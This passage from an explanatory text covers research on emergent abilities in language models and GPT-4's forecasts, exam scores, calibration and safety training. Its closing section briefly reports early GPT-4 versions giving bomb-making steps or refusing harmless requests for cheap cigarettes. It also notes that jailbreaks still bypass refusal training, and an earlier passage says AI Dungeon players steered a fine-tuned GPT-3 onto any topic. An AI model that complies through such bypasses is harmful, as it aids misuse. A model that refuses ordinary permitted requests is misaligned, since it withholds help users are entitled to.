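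Several of the other examples came from BIG-bench. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to the benchmark, 450 people from 132 institutions assembled its 204 tasks, aiming for problems they believed were beyond the models of the time. Scores and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) both improved with scale but remained poor compared with those of human experts. Tasks that relied mainly on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually and predictably. Sudden breakthroughs occurred mostly on tasks that had several steps or that the BIG-bench team considered to have brittle scoring, so the suspicion that scoring was partly responsible dates from when sudden emergence was first claimed.

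Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing on dozens of other BIG-bench tasks. Wei and colleagues thought new abilities were most likely to appear on these tasks.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

A few months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that the smooth fall in loss makes it less risky to invest in a larger model, because the developer can expect it to be better on average. But the developer can't tell which particular abilities it will have, including harmful ones. Companies therefore have a reason to build larger models quickly and little ability to foresee the consequences.

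They compared the situation to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task accounts for very little of it. Suppose that one training token in a million is part of the answer to a three-digit sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right token there rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The contribution to the change in average loss is

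$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 0.000003.$$

Nobody could detect this on a chart where a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.52. These proportions are invented, but they show that a model could go from failing at addition to doing it reliably without any visible bend in the loss curve.

Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples besides GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The share of a Google model's programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. The programming gain is smaller, but it is better evidence of an abrupt change because the two models were close in size.

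These abilities are harmless, but a harmful one could appear in the same way. If small models lack it, developers can't study it in them, and safety tests on those models may give false reassurance. Ganguli and colleagues added that people may overlook an ability even in a finished model until someone tries the right prompt. For example, the game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

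### Three separate questions

People who disagree about emergence are often asking different questions. Some want to know whether anything inside the model changes sharply with scale. Others care whether the change is sharp on a measure that matters in practice, such as whether the model gets a sum right. Developers and regulators mostly want to know whether they can predict the change. These questions can have different answers, because a sudden change may be predictable, like water boiling at a known temperature, and a gradual one may be unpredictable, like the drift of a share price.

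The word "emergent" adds to the confusion, because calling an ability emergent needn't imply that it appeared suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists other definitions in use, including any property that a model has without explicit training for it, and any property that it learned from its pretraining data. By the first definition, translation was emergent in GPT-2, even if it improved gradually. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that researchers have called numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent in this looser sense.

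### Scoring all or nothing

Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the best-known objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that a smooth improvement can look sudden if the tester gives credit only for a perfect answer.

Suppose an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

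$$P(\text{whole answer right})=p^k,\qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens}=k(1-p).$$

For an answer with five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step raises the chance of getting a token right by 0.2, which removes one wrong token on average. The all-or-nothing score rises by 14 points in the first step and 42 in the second. With longer answers, this score stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply.

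A test with few questions makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time will produce a perfect five-token answer about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will almost certainly score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four publicly available GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. Even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing score once the researchers added many more test questions. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts.

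They then looked at published BIG-bench results and found that at most 5 of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. More than 92% of the claimed cases used either exact match or ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two metrics are used, since widely used metrics would account for many of the cases anyway.

A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs on BIG-bench were public. When the team took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

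The team also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress images and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not that it did so in every published case.

Some jumps would probably also appear by luck, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to examine.

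The paper's conclusion was more modest than its reputation suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, but that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they had no new outputs from the models behind several of the strongest cases for emergence. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

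### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

We can use Brown's results for three-digit addition to roughly check how much of the jump is due to the scoring rule. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube root of the accuracy is an estimate of how often GPT-3 got a single digit right.

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Estimated chance of getting each digit right |
|---|---|---|
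| 125 million | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.6% | 18% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

From 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, the whole-answer score grew about ninetyfold, while the estimate for each digit grew only about four and a half times. The scoring rule therefore accounts for much of the jump, but the estimate in the last column still speeds up. It rises by only 8 points over a fiftyfold increase in size up to 6.7 billion parameters, then doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion. The estimate is crude, since many of the sums have four digits and an error in carrying can make more than one digit wrong. But it suggests that addition did improve faster at that point. Schaeffer's test could not have detected this because none of its four models had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

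Wei and colleagues had discussed this objection before Schaeffer's team raised it. They agreed that exact match can hide gradual progress, but noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the answer is a single choice, not a string of tokens that must all be correct. They also argued that a jump in correct final answers doesn't explain why the intermediate steps became better than chance.

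Schaeffer's team replied that multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing too. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit if it gives the right one a probability of 0.49 and full credit if it gives it 0.51. A small change in probability can therefore cause a large change in the overall score, but only if many questions pass the halfway point at about the same scale. If some questions are much easier than others, they will pass it at different scales and the score will rise gradually. A jump on a multiple-choice test could therefore come from the metric, and LaMDA's Brier scores are evidence that some jumps did. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

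People also often need an all-or-nothing score. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If a model's share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 59%, it goes from useless to sometimes useful for a user, even if its chance of getting each token right rose steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. They knew of no studies on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

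A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if forecasters can convert it into the score they care about. On six BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance, but they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. Schaeffer's formula gives such a prediction, at least for short answers with roughly independent errors, but it magnifies errors in p. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.9 and it is actually 0.85, the predicted accuracy on a five-token answer is 59% and the actual accuracy is 44%. For a 20-token answer, the figures are 12% and 4%, so the forecast is about three times the actual accuracy.

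### Probability on the wrong answers

A year later, some of the same researchers explained why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even with a smoother metric. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the calculation from loss to accuracy in five families of open models on twelve benchmarks.

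A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, not only the options on the test. To score it, the tester takes the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{right option})=\frac{p(\text{right option})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The wrong options now affect the result. This invented example shows how a larger model can assign a higher probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong.

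| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of a tempting wrong option | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Probability of each of two other wrong options | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on this question | Right | Wrong |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The larger model gives the right option twice as much probability, so its loss on that option is lower. But it has also learned to give the tempting wrong option an even higher probability, because that option is plausible text, so it now picks the wrong answer. The Brier score also gets worse, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

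To measure this effect, the team calculated how closely each question's score correlated with training compute. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right option's probability. When they rescaled that probability to count only the listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

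In 2023, Schaeffer and his co-authors had recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting, but the new results showed that a metric can be continuous and still hard to predict. Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which the team thought might be possible. The study tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how these probabilities behave in the largest models.

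### Loss thresholds

Loss may be a better guide than the number of parameters to when an ability appears. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve datasets at regular points during training.

Models of different sizes scored about the same whenever their loss was the same. On eight datasets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. The other four datasets were exam questions in English and in Chinese, and the GSM8K word problems in both languages. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues confirmed the link between loss and scores with 28 smaller models trained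 from scratch, none of which clearly beat guessing on the four harder datasets.

They then repeated the exam tests with the continuous metrics that Schaeffer's team had recommended. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability on every question. So the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one. This is the best evidence against the view that all jumps come from the metric, because the models began to beat chance at the same point when the metric changed.

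However, Du and colleagues found that only the start of the improvement was sudden. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually as loss continued to fall. On a chart with only a few widely spaced model sizes, this gradual climb could look like a sudden jump.

They proposed to define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Writing η for the threshold, the score above guessing is

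$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}f(L)&\text{if }L<\eta\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where f rises as the loss L falls. A model can reach a given loss through more parameters or more text, so the size needed for an ability is not fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 on the text that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula for that text gives the following sizes.

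| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 300 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 billion |

Du and colleagues measured loss on different text with a different tokenizer, so these are not real thresholds for exam questions. But the pattern explains how LLaMA-13B could beat GPT-3 on MMLU and why the sizes Wei and colleagues listed soon became outdated.

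It is less clear why a threshold exists. Du and colleagues suggested that the four datasets with thresholds were harder than the rest. They also compared the thresholds to grokking, in which a small network trained on a narrow task performs at chance for a long time and then learns the general rule. For problems with several steps, Wei and colleagues had suggested that a network may need a minimum number of layers to carry out the steps in order. That can't explain the thresholds Du and colleagues found, because their three models differed in size but began to improve at the same loss.

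Later results mostly support the link between abilities and loss when the training data stays the same. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained small models to resume a sequence that had appeared earlier in their input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly learned it at about the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal abilities, even when their architectures and tokenizers differ.

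The link between loss and ability is weaker when the training data changes. Du and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on different text had low loss but weren't as good at in-context learning as that loss would suggest. A loss threshold measured on one company's data is therefore of little use to another. Even with the same data, finding the threshold for one ability doesn't show where the next threshold is, and Du and colleagues said there was no guarantee that larger models would reach any new thresholds.

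### In-context learning and random seeds

Lu and colleagues (2023) attributed emergent abilities to in-context learning. Most of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected used few-shot prompts. If larger models make better use of examples, their scores could rise on many unrelated tasks at about the same scale, even if the models learned nothing new about those tasks. The experiments with "foo" and "bar" as labels give this some support, since on one test only the largest PaLM scored well above chance.

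But this explanation can't cover every case, because GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition also rose steeply across its three largest versions when the prompt held no examples. Where the explanation does apply, it reduces many questions to a single unanswered one, which is why models get better at using examples when they do.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggested that differences between random seeds may help explain the apparent jumps. A seed is the number that determines a model's random starting parameters and often the order of its training text. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data with different seeds, can turn out differently. Suppose that each training run either learns a skill or doesn't, and that the chance of learning it is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. The average over many runs would rise steadily. A developer who trained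 one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. Large models are so expensive that developers seldom train one twice, so published charts usually can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

Differences between seeds affect forecasts. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) predicted a large model's score from smaller models with a mean error of 10.2 percentage points when they used one seed at each scale. When they averaged several seeds, the error was 3.3 points. A single run at each size can therefore be misleading, though this doesn't show that runs divide neatly into successes and failures.

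### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Forecasting performance on individual tasks remains difficult. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, or fall and later recover. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results before it had finished training the model, but it selected which tests to report, so its success is weak evidence that results on other tests can be forecast.

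The small models that forecasts start from are part of the difficulty. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and found that the smallest were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They could not find a reliable scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 combinations the law was accurate. Poor tuning lowers a small model's performance, so it could make an ability appear to start later or more abruptly than it does. However, their experiments measured loss and did not test this for particular abilities.

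A harder problem is that small models often get nothing right, which leaves no trend to extend. One solution is to replace accuracy with a score that already varies among small models, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, but the predicted score must then be converted back to accuracy. Another is to let each model try a problem until it succeeds, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will need about 1,000 attempts.

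According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data from the task itself and fitted a law to the effect of that amount. The law then gives a prediction for a model without fine-tuning.

Van Adrichem's team made the tasks easier by giving the models hints. In one version, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. In another, it includes the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has the solution influences each token the weaker model writes. With enough help, even a small model solves some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows.

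Their formula combines the hint level H with the scale of the model C, which for pretrained models is the logarithm of the training compute to base 10:

$$\text{accuracy}=\max\big(F,\;L+(A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\big)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L is the lowest, and F is a floor where scores stay until the ability appears. In the formula, extra help and extra compute can substitute for each other. If β₁ were 1.5 and β₂ were 6, for example, raising H by 0.25 would help as much as ten times the compute. The team fits the formula to small models with hints, then sets H to zero to predict how a large model will do without hints.

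They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2% of the GSM8K problems, and the largest solved 25.9%. A law fitted to the hinted scores of models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary law fitted to the same models' scores without hints was off by 13 points, and using models up to 10²² FLOP hardly improved the prediction.

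The team also tried the method on two harder benchmarks, using post-trained models from several families. Across all of these, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the most extreme case, an ordinary scaling law based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would get nearly everything right on a mathematics competition. The model got 12% right, and the forecast with hints was 3 points off.

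These results weaken the claim that nobody can forecast an emergent ability from models that lack it. The largest Delphi model used 1,000 times the compute of the best model used to make the forecast, and an ordinary chart would have shown a flat line followed by a jump. But the team already had the large models' scores when they developed the method, which made the task easier than predicting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet. Delphi was also the only model series in the study built specifically to measure the effects of scale.

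The question of which metric matters also remains. The team ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, first by average accuracy and then by how often they got a question right at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings agreed little more than they would by chance. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the second measure, because a person who can check the results needs only one success.

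Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will also help safety teams, because tests of dangerous abilities are expensive to repeat. They estimate that one attempt at a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model attacks a simulated computer network costs about $3,000 to $5,000. They have not yet tried the method on such tests. The hints come from worked solutions, so a tester would have to know how to do the dangerous task before forecasting when a model could do it without hints.

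## GPT-4 in 2023: which results were forecast and what preference training changed

Unlike van Adrichem's team, OpenAI forecast two results for GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, before it had the model's scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains few details about the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer that takes images and text as input and produces text. OpenAI pretrained it on public and licensed data, nearly all from before the end of September 2021, and then applied RLHF. The company withheld the parameter count, training compute, hardware, dataset make-up and training method, citing competition and safety. It had published the parameter count, number of training tokens and compute for GPT-3. Without these details, outsiders can't work out how much of GPT-4's improvement came from size, data or better methods.

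### The loss forecast

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings. OpenAI therefore tuned its methods on small models and wanted evidence that they would still work at full size. It took models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute and fitted a curve to their final losses:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

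An invented example shows why the constant matters. GPT-4's compute is scaled to 1, with a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. The last column gives the values from a power law with no constant, fitted to the two small models.

| Training compute | Loss with the constant | Loss from a plain power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.02 |

Both curves fit the small models exactly, but their predictions for the large model differ by 15%. A forecaster needs several small models to detect the bend in the curve.

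The result is good evidence that OpenAI's training methods behaved predictably over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. It is less useful to others because OpenAI reported compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The loss on OpenAI's internal code also doesn't show which exams the model will pass.

### The programming forecast

For a more practical measure, OpenAI used HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law:

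$$-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\big]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

P is a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose that α = 0.75, k = 0.2, and all problems in P are equally hard.

| Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 47% |

On an ordinary chart, the pass rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. The values in the middle column shrink by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute, so a forecaster can extrapolate them.

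This works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many tries.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training began. On the third-easiest bucket, a curve fitted to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute predicted the result very accurately. OpenAI charted only that bucket, but wrote that the other forecasts did almost as well. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI did not say by how much or why.

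OpenAI recorded the forecasts in advance, so it could not have adjusted the formula to fit the results. The forecasts covered how much better GPT-4 would get at problems that smaller models could already solve sometimes, not whether it would gain abilities they lacked. OpenAI accepted that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, for example, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reported no advance forecasts for exams or harmful abilities, though it hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal.

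### MMLU and other benchmarks

The clearest measure of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is MMLU, a set of exam questions on which random guessing scores 25%. Every model in the table had five example questions in its prompt. Touvron and colleagues compiled the first five scores, and OpenAI reported the other two.

| Model | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 67.5 |
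| PaLM-540B | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 |

GPT-4 got 13.6% of MMLU questions wrong, less than half as many as GPT-3.5. Preference training can't explain this, because OpenAI ran MMLU and its other academic benchmarks on the base model, before preference training. Memorised test material also seems unlikely to explain it, since OpenAI estimated that about 0.6% of MMLU questions overlapped with the pretraining data.

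OpenAI also machine-translated MMLU into 26 languages. In 24 of them, GPT-4 beat the best score any earlier model had achieved in English. These included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have relatively little text online. Translation errors may have lowered some scores, while proper nouns left in English may have raised others.

The next table compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with the best earlier system on each test, which may have been built or trained for that test. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, which uses F1.

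| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 85.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| School science questions (ARC) | 85.2 | 96.3 | 86.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 81.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 48.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 57.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |

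Specialised systems still beat GPT-3 on most tests in 2020, but by 2023 a general model with a prompt beat them on every test here except DROP. Two of GPT-4's leads are doubtful. A quarter of the HumanEval problems overlapped with its pretraining data, and it scored 65.6% on the rest, no better than the earlier record. OpenAI had also mixed part of GSM8K's training set into the pretraining data, and suggested treating the 92.0% score as something between a true few-shot result and the result of training for the test. OpenAI listed chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4 on GSM8K but not for GPT-3.5, so the prompt may explain part of the gap between them.

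OpenAI reported no BIG-bench results for GPT-4 because it found that parts of the benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training data. Much of the argument about emergent abilities had relied on BIG-bench, so this evidence was missing for GPT-4.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index so that it can compare models even after they reach the top score on individual tests. In the November 2026 figures relayed by Globaia, GPT-4 has 122 points and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has 174. That 52-point gap is more than two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and GPT-5 (2025), the two models used to set the scale.

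### Exams written for people

GPT-4's exam results drew far more public attention than its benchmark scores. OpenAI used the preference-trained model for the exams. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained worked explanations from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. OpenAI mostly hired experienced markers to grade the essays. The table shows some of the results, with estimated percentiles among human candidates in brackets.

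| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admission) | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
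| AMC 10 (mathematics competition) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 improved greatly on some exams and not at all on others. Its score on the AMC 10 fell, though that exam has only 25 questions. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the programming site Leetcode but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

To check whether GPT-4 had seen the exam questions in training, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, then searched the pretraining data for three random 50-character pieces of each question. It compared GPT-4's score on the whole exam with its score on the unmatched questions, and reported the lower one. The search flagged 39% of the LSAT, but GPT-4's score would have risen to 169 without those questions. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, removing flagged questions lowered its accuracy from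 73% to 60%, but left only ten questions. Both GRE essay tasks were in the data, so OpenAI had no unmatched task for comparison. Across the exams, removing flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. The search would miss reworded questions, as would OpenAI's earlier search for GPT-3, and OpenAI didn't check the preference-training data.

### The bar-exam percentile

Critics have challenged the bar-exam claim more than any other, although the search found no bar-exam questions in the pretraining data. OpenAI put GPT-4 in the top 10% of candidates. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) could find no official percentiles for this exam and no source in OpenAI's report for the top-10% figure. GPT-4's score is close to the 90th percentile on a chart from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July,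 and they tend to score much lower than first-time candidates.

On the latest available July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates, assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 287.6. About 62% of them would score below GPT-4. The most common pass mark is 270, and about 31% would fall below that. GPT-4's rank among those who pass is therefore

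$$\frac{62-31}{100-31}\approx 45\%.$$

It did much worse on the essays, which count for half the marks, ranking at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, with 75.6% of answers correct against 75.7% in the original test. He doubted the essay score because the markers were lawyers without training as bar examiners and did not report using a formal marking scheme. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile.

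The prompt affected GPT-4's score here too. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included more context and some worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at about the 64th and 87th percentiles.

GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5, which would rank at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates. GPT-4's score would pass the bar exam at the usual mark. But "top 10%" overstated how it compared with people entering the profession, and a bar exam is a poor imitation of a lawyer's work.

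### Before and after preference training

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of the exams to both the base model and the RLHF model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Their scores differed more on individual exams. The RLHF model scored higher on 13 of the 28 and lower on 15.

| Multiple-choice test | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
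| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| **Average of all 28** | **73.7%** | **74.0%** |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. The microeconomics test has 30 questions, so its drop of 13 points amounts to four answers. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. That fits the evidence for multiple-choice questions, where worked examples in the prompt made the task clear to the base model too. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays, because the essay prompts used simple instructions, which would have favoured the model trained to follow them.

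On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular false ones, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, although it had scored 16 points higher on MMLU. After RLHF, GPT-4 did much better and could, for example, reject the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. It still got some misleading questions wrong. When asked for the surname of a guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins.

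Preference training seems to have had a much larger effect on which answers GPT-4 gave than on how many exam questions it could answer. The TruthfulQA result calls for some caution because OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test.

### Calibration

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this. Imagine two models that each answer 200 questions:

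| | Answers | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Model B | 150 | 95% | 120 |
| | 50 | 60% | 30 |

Both get 150 answers right, or 75%. Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is 95% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time. One common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group b by its number of answers:

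$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

For model A this is zero. For model B it is (150/200) × 15 points, or about 11 points.

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU by comparing the probability the model gave each answer option, A to D, with how often that option was right. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

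OpenAI did not explain the change, but the two training objectives suggest a reason. Suppose that in contexts a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, its expected loss in pretraining is

$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.6, so pretraining rewards an accurate estimate. RLHF instead multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward for A is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the odds of A go from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, and its probability rises from 60% to 92%. The model has gained no new information about which answer is right.

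This makes it harder to spot likely errors from the model's probabilities. For example, a company might have a person check any answer with a probability below 70%. That rule catches the answers most likely to be wrong if the model is calibrated, but more wrong answers could get past it after preference training.

### Refusing harmful requests

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a relative figure, so if GPT-3.5 had complied with 50 of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have complied with 9. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On prompts meant to test for toxic text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

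These figures compare two different models, so unlike the exam comparison, they don't isolate the effect of preference training. But OpenAI had specific reasons to expect an improvement. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful output from early versions, and OpenAI used their findings as training data. It also added rewards from its rule-based classifiers.

Examples from different stages of development show the training correcting both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. An early version gave general steps for making a bomb, while a later one refused. An early version also refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later one warned about smoking and then suggested some places. Users could still get disallowed answers through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass the training, so OpenAI also recommended monitoring for abuse.

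## Does training after pretraining add ability or bring it out?

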